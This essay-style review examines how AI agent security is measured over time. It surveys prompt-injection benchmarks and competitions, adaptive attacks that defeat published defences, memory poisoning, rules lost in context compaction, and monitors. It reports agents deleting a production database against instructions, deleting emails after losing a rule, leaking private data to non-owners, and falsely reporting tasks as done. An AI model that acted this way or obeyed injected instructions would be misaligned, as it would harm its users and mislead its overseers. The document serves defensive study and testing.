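Suppose incidents occur evenly over a study of T months, and the delay before discovery follows an exponential distribution with an average of L months. In an exponential distribution, an undiscovered incident is as likely to come to light in the next week if it is old as if it is new. If an incident happens with s months of the study left, the chance that someone discovers it in time is 1 − e^(−s/L). Averaging over all values of s from 0 to T gives the share of incidents known by the end of the study:

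1 − (L/T) × (1 − e^(−T/L))

If incidents take an average of three months to be discovered, a one-month study reveals about 15% of the incidents that occur during it, and a twelve-month study reveals about 75%. The three-month average is an assumption, and the delays in published incidents vary widely.

The rule of three then applies to the incidents that someone could have discovered, so the effective exposure is the number of agent-months multiplied by this share. The table compares three studies of 30,000 agent-months that ended with no known incidents. The claims in the third column still depend on agents failing independently.

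| Study | Incidents known by the end | Claim the clean record supports | Months in which a shared failure could occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 agents for 1 month | 15% | Fewer than 1 incident per 1,500 agent-months | 1 |
| 2,500 agents for 12 months | 75% | Fewer than 1 per 7,500 | 12 |
| 1,000 agents for 30 months | 90% | Fewer than 1 per 9,000 | 30 |

Researchers can recover much of this loss without running more agents. If they study one month of activity and keep looking for incidents from that month for another nine months, they should find about 96% of them. This requires the offices to keep their logs and someone to keep looking. Waiting does not address shared failures or attackers who have yet to learn. The calculation also assumes that every incident eventually comes to light, but some never will.

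### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

The rule of three wastes information from a clean test because it treats every clean trial alike. A planted message that has no chance of fooling the email agent counts the same as one that would have fooled it on the next attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for using these near misses, which is the best argument for relying on short tests.

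A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a safe answer many times and a harmful one occasionally. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it by repeating the query, or by directly calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular text. A test of 1,000 queries then gives 1,000 probabilities, most of them tiny, instead of 1,000 passes.

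The forecast depends on the largest of these probabilities. The worst query in a larger deployment will usually be worse than any in the test, and extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, can predict how much worse. The researchers convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). For many distributions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed them. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. With 1,000 queries, they can observe how the probability rises from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% and project it to the top 0.001%, which corresponds to the worst query in a deployment of 100,000.

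They tested the method mainly on attempts to get Anthropic's models to provide information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all the sizes and models they tried. The average error was still a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the remaining forecasts must have missed by factors of thousands. Those misses concern very small probabilities, and in absolute terms the average errors were all below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of mistake, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries.

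The researchers' closest measure to an incident rate is aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once. Their forecasts of this risk from 1,000 queries, for deployments of up to 500,000, were off by a factor of about 20 on average. That is too imprecise to support a claim of one incident per 10,000 agent-months, but it may be enough to show a developer that a failure absent from the test is likely to appear after release, which a clean test alone would not reveal.

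The evidence for agents is more limited. Jones and colleagues also forecast with good accuracy whether a model would choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but the actions were options in multiple-choice questions that the same model had written. They acknowledge that such answers may not reflect what a model does in more open situations. An agent that reads mail, updates its memory and calls several tools also does not produce a single answer whose probability a researcher can calculate. The researcher would have to repeat the whole run many times for each planted message.

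The method's main assumption is that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of queries, by at most three orders of magnitude, and their simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's replies. They say that real attackers may adapt and that users may put models to new uses. An email agent's developer can therefore use the method to estimate what might happen if 100,000 messages like the test messages arrived tomorrow, but not to forecast what attackers will write in November or what the agent's memory will contain by then.

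The researchers suggest also using the method to monitor models after release, when the highest elicitation probability would continuously measure how close a model is to a failure. Each month's real queries would replace the guesses in the original test, making the forecasts less sensitive to changes in use. An office that did this for its email agent would see the risk rising before the first incident if the new attacks resembled something it had already received.

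## Tests that last minutes or hours

Most published figures on agent security come from tests in which researchers attack an agent in a simulated workplace and count how often the attacks succeed. The agent usually takes only a few steps before the test ends. These tests have become much tougher in recent years because the attackers now learn from their failures. Two test designs from 2026 also try to measure change over time, with mixed results.

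### How a test works

One scenario in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) closely resembles the office's email agent. In it, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The researchers script the conversation up to that point and let the attacker write part of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker wants the agent to mark an email about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent then gets one turn, in which it can call several tools.

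A program then checks whether the agent carried out the harmful action, and a second AI model reads the agent's reply to see whether it reveals the attack. In most of the scenarios, an attack succeeds only if it passes both checks. An office whose agent failed in this way would probably find out only when it missed the deadline. The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts.

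AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the model for many tests of this kind. It gives agents routine office, chat, travel and banking tasks and hides instructions in the data that their tools return. It has 97 tasks and 629 security cases, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Researchers run the tasks with and without the hidden instructions, so they can also see whether a defence stops the agent from doing its work.

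AgentDojo's built-in attacks are fixed texts, so anyone building a defence can study them first. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) points out that a fixed set measures whether a defence recognises known attacks, not whether it would work against reworded versions. Each run also starts with the same simulated office data and an agent that has no history there, except in AgentLAB and a few other benchmarks that test planted memories.

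### Success rates rise with the number of attempts

Even a short test can give the attacker time to learn. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li set AI attackers against three leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in 21 scenarios. On the first attempt, 0–1% of the attacks succeeded. When the attacker could read each reply and try again for up to 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0% succeeded. Each round was a new conversation for the agent, so only the attacker could learn from earlier rounds.

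Attacks succeed even more often when the attacker has a larger budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget in the study. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tries the attacker had.

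Test results also depend on the attacker and the scenario. When Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacking models, they had up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best single attacker found. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 36% to 80%) and only 7% of the time against GPT-5.4 (1% to 30%). An office that chose between them by overall score could easily pick the model that is more vulnerable in its own kind of work.

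These benchmarks focus mostly on prompt injection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, acknowledges that many agent security issues still lack standard benchmarks or methods of adversarial testing. For example, a high score on a prompt injection benchmark doesn't show whether an agent's permissions have grown too broad.

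### Competitions with hundreds of attackers

Public competitions attract more varied attackers than a laboratory can hire. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the two best-documented ones with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, and Dziemian and colleagues describe its successor.

| | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
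|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Participants succeeded in about 3.4% of attempts in the first competition and 3.2% in the second. Comparing these rates can't show how much security improved over the year, because the second competition used different models and scenarios, required attackers to hide their success from the user, and left out attacks typed directly into the chat. Leaving out direct attacks could by itself shift the result a lot, because in the first competition they succeeded in 5.7% of sessions on average, compared with 27.1% for attacks hidden in outside data.

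The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further competitions in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, as well as a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents as companies ship them. Such a series could become a longitudinal study, but Dziemian and colleagues plan to bring in new scenarios and the latest models each time, which keeps the competition difficult but leaves nothing constant to compare. Keeping a few old models and scenarios in every round would make the rounds much easier to compare.

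The competitions show that the weaknesses exist. In the first, participants got every model to commit every type of violation at least once. In the second, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and 8.5% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust.

The 0.5% success rate can't be reliably turned into a forecast for the office. Calculating that 100 hostile messages would have a 39% chance of at least one success assumes that each message has an independent 0.5% chance. In the competition, attackers beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted and never in the other 24, so the risk to an office depends heavily on which group of scenarios its work resembles. The attackers could also read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that an outsider would lack. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an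 upper bound on what can go wrong in a single turn, and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks.

Over the two main weeks, successful attacks on each model increased roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants weren't running out of ideas. For several models the pace picked up partway through, possibly because participants had found an approach they could reuse. One participant's template, with minimal changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Someone who tested an agent in the days before that template was found would have overestimated its security.

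### Attacks that carry over to other models

Attacks transferred between models in both competitions. In the first, attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on other models too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. For the second, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on the 13 competing models and two others. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, but none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

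One message can fool several suppliers' models, so recruiting offices with different suppliers gives a study less independent evidence than it otherwise would. The competitions can't show how much less, because that also depends on whether attackers send the same message to everyone.

Short tests work best for comparing versions under identical attacks, as the reruns also show. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, failed against 16% of the attacks, and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed against 45%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model because participants had developed some of the attacks against it. But those were at most 369 of the 2,679 attacks, and without them its failure rate would still be at least 36%. Gemini 3 Pro clearly resists these attacks better, but no participant had yet tried to beat it. Attackers who worked on it for two weeks would have found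 attacks that aren't in the set.

### Defences that passed fixed tests

The same problem affects defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' own attempts to get forbidden output from a model). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

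The attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from as low as 1% with the built-in attacks to above 95% for two defences that change the model's instructions, and from 2% to 96% for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions. The best of four filters that screen text for attacks let 71% of attacks through. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated attack succeeded in 69% of them.

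Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already bypassed all eight defences they tested in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with success rates consistently above 50%.

Adaptive tests are probably the most useful short tests for anyone who cares about the long term. Only the attacks changed between the 2% and the 96%; the defence and the benchmark tasks stayed the same. An office's mail filter can lose its value in the same way, even if nothing in the office changes. An adaptive test tries some of those future attacks now, and a defence that fails one today has little chance of lasting a year against determined attackers.

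Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. Nasr and colleagues say that testing can't prove a defence robust, and that the best an evaluator can do is try hard to break it and fail. Their rates also aren't a forecast of losses, because they gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of what an office receives.

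*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine defence configurations and more than 20,000 attacks by an AI attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that didn't break was ordinary program code that checks each reply before the user sees it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Those attacks weren't independent, because one attacker kept building on its own earlier attempts, so the rule of three can't be used to put the leak rate below 1 in 5,000. The attacks also aimed to extract secrets, and a check on replies would not stop an email agent from paying the wrong supplier.

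*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* is more cautious about such outside controls. It warns that the field may be repeating its mistake if it trusts them before strong attackers have tried to beat them, and it proposes a test in which the attacker knows the control's rules. Such tests are expensive, so they tend to cover fewer situations than weaker ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* limited its adaptive attacks to a subset of 40 cases because running them on every case would have cost too much.

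### IBM's second look

A simple way to extend a test over time is to return to the subject later. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) set out to judge whether agent security had improved since their team at IBM carried out two penetration tests in 2025. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a real system to find its weaknesses. The first test targeted a proprietary assistant that helps developers fix reported bugs, and the second targeted a proprietary platform on which customers build their own agents.

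The testers found serious weaknesses in both. Someone with permission only to file a bug report could distort the fixes the assistant proposed and even run commands on the machines that hosted it. The existing monitoring didn't flag the malicious activity because it came from a trusted internal service. On the platform, data stayed in storage between sessions, so one customer might have been able to see traces of another's work. A benchmark that starts every run from a clean copy can't reveal that kind of fault.

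For the later state, however, Eykholt and colleagues reviewed a different product, the open-source assistant OpenClaw, as it stood in February 2026. They found that it had several layers of protection, including lists of permitted users and isolated environments for tools, but that its main session ran outside any isolation by default and typically had all the user's privileges. They argue that OpenClaw represents the field well because companies often borrow from open-source projects.

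The 2025 and 2026 studies differ in too many ways to show whether agents became more or less secure over that year. The 2025 study attacked running copies of two company products, while the 2026 study mainly analysed the design and code of a public one. Together they show that broad privileges and weak isolation turned up in different products within about a year. The team had reported the 2025 weaknesses to the developers. Repeating the same attacks on the same two products would have shown whether the repairs worked, and a third round of tests might have shown whether they lasted.

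### Replaying old incidents on new models

ROGUE-AI, a system for rebuilding reported incidents offline, comes closer to a repeatable measurement. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used it to give current models the same decisions. In one of the incidents, in July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database although the user had forbidden any changes. According to the report, the cause was a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. In the replication, an agent that tests its own bug fix wipes the live records. A matched control differs only in that the tests use a temporary database.

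The system used 253 reports to build 108 replications of 96 incidents. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, but in at most 1% of control runs. This is much stronger evidence than a news report that an agent once did something harmful, because the controls show that the hazard blamed for the harm still leads current models to make the same mistake.

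The paper's headline figure is that ROGUE-AI reproduced 89% of the replications, but the five models reproduced only 57 of the 108 in the main runs. Another 39 were reproduced later, 23 of them only with older or weaker models and 16 after the researchers had revised the simulation or allowed more steps. AI agents also did most of the work of building the replications. When a different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the originals, the two versions agreed in only 6 cases on whether the harm recurred.

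Wang and colleagues then repeated 15 well-known cases with one model, GPT-5.6-luna. The Replit deletion recurred in 0 of 60 sessions. In another case, an agent had read data from a parks website outside its task, and this harm recurred in 30 of 30 sessions. By the rule of three, the chance per session in these simulations is below about 5% for the deletion and above about 90% for the data reading.

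Neither result shows how the risk has changed since the original incident, because few reports name the model involved, so there is no earlier measurement to compare with. The zero also comes from only one model. Across all five models, about half of the sessions in the Replit simulation ended with the live records gone. Each of the 60 sessions started fresh, so they don't show how the agent would behave after a year of service.

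Another replay is based on an incident in which an OpenClaw assistant shortened its stored context during a long job, lost the user's instruction only to suggest deletions, and then deleted more than 200 emails. GPT-5.6-luna caused no such harm in 30 sessions of the replay. It may handle the situation better, or the replay may leave out whatever had built up before the deletion. The result is consistent with both explanations. Across the study, the median session lasted between 3 and 12 turns, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues trace several failed replications to reports that omit the conversation before the harmful step.

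ROGUE-AI is most promising as a fixed test for successive releases. The researchers later ran a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which caused harm in 12% of sessions on 63 replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same 63. The remaining 45 replications are missing, 30 of them because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies, so the improvement applies only to the replications that ran. A full audit of one model costs between $0.54 and $47, cheap enough to repeat for every release. Repeated audits would show whether new models stop making old mistakes, but developers could also start training their models to pass them.

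The study also has some evidence on the outside controls whose durability is in doubt. With checks on an agent's tools, such as spending caps and lists of permitted actions, the five models together caused harm in 26 of 730 sessions. Under attacks rewritten to get around those checks, they caused harm in 98 of 352. With controls that track where data came from, they caused harm in none of 141 ordinary sessions and in 3 of 62 under rewritten attacks. The rewritten attacks covered fewer incidents, so the before-and-after figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between the two kinds of control is large.

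The incidents raise doubts about what most benchmarks measure. The catalogue includes 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products, and 76 of them were prompt injections. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in actual use, only 2 were prompt injections, and 62 involved no attacker. This may partly reflect what people notice, since a deleted database is obvious, while a successful prompt injection may hide its traces, as the competition's rules required. Still, an office that tested its agent only for prompt injection would miss most of the kinds of harm that people have reported.

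An office can therefore use short tests to show that a weakness exists, or to choose between two versions that faced the same attacks. It can't get an incident rate from them, partly because harm depends so much on the surroundings. In ROGUE-AI, differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the models explained only 2%. The office's own mailbox, permissions and habits, which a standard test doesn't include, may well matter more than the model it buys.

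Models may also recognise a test and behave more carefully than they would in real use. More runs of the same test wouldn't correct this, because every run would have the same bias. Wang and colleagues checked whether models recognised the real incidents behind the tests by showing three models the opening of each replication. The models named the right incident for only 12 of the 108, and those 12 led to harm about as often as the rest (7 of 12, compared with 48 of 96). Familiarity with the news stories therefore probably didn't distort the results much. But a model that can't name the incident may still suspect that the company and its database are invented, and this check wouldn't detect that suspicion.

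## Long simulations and live trials of weeks or months

An agent can become less secure over time even if nobody replaces its model. The software around the model may drop a safety rule when it shortens the agent's history. A false note may stay in memory and distort later decisions. People may give the agent more permissions. A series of steps that each look acceptable may end in a leak. Researchers have reproduced several of these changes in simulations. They have also run live agents for two weeks and for several months, although neither trial set out to measure how security changes.

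### Rules that disappear from a summary

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around a long-running agent periodically replaces older messages with a short summary, a process called compaction. The summary is meant to let the agent continue its current task, so it tends to record what the agent was doing and omit rules stated long before. If an office tells its email agent on Monday never to send contracts outside the company, the agent may no longer have that instruction by Wednesday.

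*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often this leads an agent to break a rule. Each simulated session begins with a rule, continues with a long stretch of harmless work and ends with a request that would break the rule. Five of the nine tasks involve a company's own rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders or a $100 spending limit. The other four involve actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. A program checks the agent's final tool call for violations, such as a recipient outside the company, so nobody has to judge whether the agent broke the rule.

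In Chen's study, none of the seven models broke a rule that was still in their context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of sessions. The rate was 59% for both DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5, but 0% for GLM-5.1. The 30% figure comes from only 189 sessions, because the study's 1,323 sessions were split across seven conditions, including attacks and defences. In a larger run with five of the models, compaction raised the rate by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

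Several checks make it fairly clear that the missing rule, not the length of the session, causes the violations. The models never broke the rule when an AI judge found it in the shortened history, but they broke it 38% of the time when the judge found it missing. Chen also gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and it broke the rule in 60% of sessions. Restoring the rule to the same summary brought the rate back to zero.

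GLM-5.1's good score depended on which model wrote the summaries it worked from. It broke rules in 7% of sessions when working from its own summaries and in 53% when working from DeepSeek's. An office that buys an agent because its model behaves well could therefore lose that benefit if another model writes the summaries.

Repeated compaction is the closest this study comes to simulating the passage of time. Violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. That is surprisingly high, because in the main test the models took the forbidden action only 47% of the time when they had been given no rule. The tasks or models in the repeated test may have been more prone to violations, or each new summary may have made the forbidden request look more like a routine unfinished task. Chen suggests a similar explanation for why some models took the forbidden action more often after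 losing a rule in compaction than when they had never been given one.

The exact rates wouldn't carry over to an office, because Chen deliberately used short summaries. As the limit tightened from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules, but by only 6 for rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway. The rules most at risk are therefore the office's own, which a supplier's standard safety test is unlikely to include.

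This kind of drift also seems fairly easy to prevent. Violations didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, standing instructions that the software keeps out of the summary. They rose by 50 points when the same rule was an instruction from the user and by 45 when it was a note in memory. Putting the rule back after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens (words or parts of words), also reduced violations to zero in the main test.

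An office can check within an hour whether a summary keeps its rules. The OpenClaw assistant lost its user's instruction and deleted more than 200 emails, which suggests that agents also lose rules and then break them in actual use. How often this happens depends on how often an agent that has lost a rule then gets a request that would break it, which a simulation can't show.

### False notes that outlast a session

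Memory poisoning can add a false instruction, rather than remove a true one as compaction can. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hostile document could make an assistant store a false memory about its user, and whether that memory would affect a new conversation without the document. Each of its 700 test cases paired a document, such as a news article or legal filing, with a false memory. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of attempts and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more resistant, storing only 15 of the 200 false memories meant to change what an agent does.

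The researchers tested the later conversations separately, using 400 of the false memories, so that a model that seldom stored one would still face as many tests as the others. The paper describes one result, a range of 60–89%, in two ways. In the abstract, it is how often false memories led to the action the attacker wanted once the assistant had retrieved them. In the introduction, it is how often the assistant retrieved them. The introduction also gives a clearer figure for the whole process, from storing the memory to acting on it: the attacker got the intended behaviour in 41.0% to 73.9% of the conversation tests when a separate program managed the memory.

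A new conversation can begin a minute after the old one, so these results show that a false memory can outlast a session but not how long it can last. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows false memories further, through 155 series of 3 to 60 sessions made up of office, travel, banking and chat tasks. The agent starts each session with a fresh context but keeps its memory from the earlier ones. At one point the researchers add hostile text to something the agent reads, and they don't intervene again. In 31 of the series, the agent first goes through an average of 48 sessions of harmless conversation, about 500 messages, so its memory isn't empty when the attack comes.

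The benchmark has two measures, both covering only what happens after the session in which the agent reads the hostile text. "Behavioural reach" is the share of series in which the agent does what the attacker wants at least once. "Task-level behavioural reach" is the share of all later tasks in which it does so. Suppose the office's email agent reads a hostile message, then handles 40 more batches of mail and sends the attacker an invoice in one of them. That series counts as a full success for the attacker by the first measure, but only 2.5% of its later tasks count by the second. The office would want both figures, because the first shows whether the attack ever worked and the second shows how much of the agent's later work it affected.

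Yang and colleagues also trace how the false content reaches later sessions. They call it persistence when the agent retrieves the original note, and propagation when it retrieves a later note that has picked up the same content. If the email agent forwards an invoice to the attacker and then records that it did so, the false preference may be in memory twice, and deleting the original note would not be enough. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* raised the same concern about claims of recovery, and researchers can use MemoryDojo to measure the problem.

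All five memory systems in the benchmark were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Tailoring the hostile text to each memory system raised attack success by roughly 2% to 31%. This work fills much of the gap that Chu found in security benchmarks. But a series of 60 sessions might amount to only a few days of an office's mail, and the attacker gets only one attempt.

### Wider access and small steps

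An agent's permissions usually grow because people extend them. For example, Claude Code users let the agent act without approval more often as they gained experience. A simulation without people can't show how office staff would make such decisions, or whether anyone would later withdraw a permission the agent no longer needed.

Simulations can show a related change within a single task, as an agent reads more sensitive data and uses more powerful tools. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, studied 357 runs of 40 simulated tasks, with Claude Sonnet as the agent's model. After each step, they rated the run by the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful type of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. They used these ratings to place the run at one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

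The researchers then treated the runs as a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. At the mild level, an agent had a 74% chance of staying there after the next step, a 13% chance of moving to elevated and a 13% chance of going straight to a violation. At the elevated level, the chance of a violation on the next step was 7%. The probability that an agent at the mild level will commit a violation within two steps is therefore

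0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.24

The three terms cover a violation on the first step, a violation after staying at mild, and a violation after moving to elevated. Extending the calculation to five steps gives about 46%. The researchers also fitted a separate chain to each type of task. The five-step figure was then 85% for research and communication tasks, and below 5% from any starting level for system administration and debugging.

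The paper also concludes that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised. This follows from the model, in which risk never falls and the run never ends. At the critical level, for example, the chance of avoiding a violation is 93% per step, so the chance of avoiding one through 100 steps is 0.93¹⁰⁰, or less than 0.1%. Real runs end when the task is done, and 171 of the 357 ended without a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the conclusion applies only to agents that run indefinitely.

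The definition of a violation is also very broad. A run counts as a violation if the agent reads sensitive data and then does something irreversible over a network, whatever it sends. By that rule, an office's email agent would commit a violation as soon as it read one confidential message and replied to any other. The researchers accept that this may inflate the rate for communication tasks, where all 100 runs counted as violations.

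They used the chains to build a monitor, which detected 94.7% of the violations in a set of test runs and gave a false alarm in 11.8% of the clean ones. On average, it raised the alarm 3.7 steps before the violation. Most of this success may come from knowing the type of task. Across all 357 runs, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before the agent did anything would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 clean runs (12%). The study therefore supports the claim that some types of task are riskier than others more strongly than the claim that a monitor can recognise drift as it happens.

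An average run in this study lasted 8.3 steps. Another study, *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026), used four tasks of at most ten turns each, with older models such as GPT-4o. In one run, an agent refused to delete a patient's record and then tried to delete it a few turns later. That is a serious failure, but the word "drift" in a title doesn't mean that anyone observed an agent for long.

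### The simulated months in *Agent Drift*

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) covers 847 simulated workflows over periods of 3 to 18 months of simulated time. It gives a task success rate of 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifted ones. Both rates are outputs of a model, so the paper does not supply the long-term observations that the other studies lack.

In the other simulations, real language models made the decisions in artificial surroundings. When Chen reports that DeepSeek-V4 broke a rule, the model did choose the forbidden action, even though no email went out. But Rath describes modelling the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models without making clear whether those models produced any of the results. The paper also doesn't give the equations or settings that make the simulated agents change over time, so readers can't tell whether the drift emerged from the simulation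 or was one of its assumptions.

The simulated periods also contain little activity for their length. The median workflow has 127 interactions, which a busy email agent could handle in a few days.

The two success rates come from different groups of workflows, so they don't show a fall in success, even within the simulation. Rath combines twelve measures into a stability index, then compares systems that score above 0.85 with systems that score below 0.70, the "drifted" group. Because this sorts systems by how badly they behave, the drifted group is expected to look worse. For example, one of the twelve measures is how often a person has to intervene, and the drifted group needed about three times as many interventions. The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for all these differences, but a researcher can make almost any difference in a simulation statistically significant by running the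 simulation more times.

Citing these figures as field evidence is an error because a simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions. This one could support a claim about deployed agents if Rath had taken its settings from records of real deployments or checked its predictions against such records, but Rath reports doing neither. A sentence such as "agents' task success falls from 87% to 51% over 18 months" would present a comparison between two simulated groups as a measured decline in real agents.

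Readers could easily mistake the simulation for fieldwork. The abstract makes clear that it is a simulation, but the limitations section, where a careful reader would look for warnings, states that "our longest observation windows span 18 months" and that the data come from enterprise applications in financial services.

Rath's paper also reports that tests of fewer than 50 turns catch only 25% of eventual drift cases. This figure comes from the simulation too, though it may turn out to be roughly right. Anyone who wants longer tests may be especially tempted to rely on it.

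The paper is more useful as a source of hypotheses and measures. A real study could borrow some of its twelve measures, such as whether an agent gives similar answers to equivalent requests months apart, or whether its choice of tools changes. It would then have to find out how much agents change on those measures in practice.

### Two weeks of deliberate attacks

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six live agents on OpenClaw in early 2026, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, persistent memory, an email account and access to a chat server. It could also run commands and rewrite its own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks, and the team encouraged the researchers to find ways to break the agents.

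The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. An agent named Ash gave someone who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine emails unrelated to that person. Another agent disclosed its fictional owner's Social Security and bank account numbers. Other attempts failed. For example, the agents refused to help fake the sender of an email.

Some of the consequences unfolded over days. Ash tried to delete a secret that someone other than its owner had emailed to it, and disabled its own email program in the process. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message in the mailbox. A day later Ash published its version of events on a social network for AI agents. The day after that, the team heard that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. A test that ended with Ash's report would have missed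 most of this and might well have recorded the deletion as a success.

In several of the team's cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. An office that learned about problems mainly from its agent's reports would therefore miss some of them, however long it kept records.

The results do not support an incident rate. Six agents running for two weeks give at most 84 agent-days, or just under three agent-months, so ten breaches come to more than three per agent-month. But this figure describes how often twenty experts succeeded in breaking agents they had been invited to break. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to establish that serious vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate how often agents fail.

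The trial also can't show whether the agents became less secure over the two weeks. Participants chose what to try and when, so a breach in the second week might reflect a participant's better idea rather than a weaker agent. The team also upgraded OpenClaw during the study, on 10 February. The agents ran around the clock but probably spent much of that time waiting, because scheduled tasks frequently failed to start and most of what the agents did began with a request from a person.

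Shapira and colleagues describe eleven representative case studies from a trial in which people were trying to cause failures. Dhodapkar and Pishori later called it an observational study that identified eleven categories of failure. That description could mislead readers, who expect an observational study to show what happens when nobody interferes.

### Fourteen months in a security operations centre

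*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes about fourteen months of fieldwork in a university's security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible intrusions. Two doctoral students joined the centre as analysts and built an agent called the Companion. It looks up the relevant logs, checks suspicious addresses against outside services and drafts a report. An analyst then decides what to do.

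The fieldwork lasted fourteen months, but the Companion was in use for only part of that time. At first only the two researchers used it, and the other analysts had it only for the last four months. The detailed analysis covers the 108 tickets, or alerts, that those analysts ran through it over about three months, from 29 April to 31 July 2026. Six analysts took part, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets.

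The study measured how people worked with the agent. In 98 of the 108 cases, the analyst used at least some of the Companion's text in the final report. Analysts agreed with its verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious) in 72 cases and kept its recommendation in 74. Most rejected recommendations came from cases that the Companion had labeled uncertain. Analysts often knew something that the agent couldn't look up, such as that students at this university regularly set up the kind of connection that had triggered an alert.

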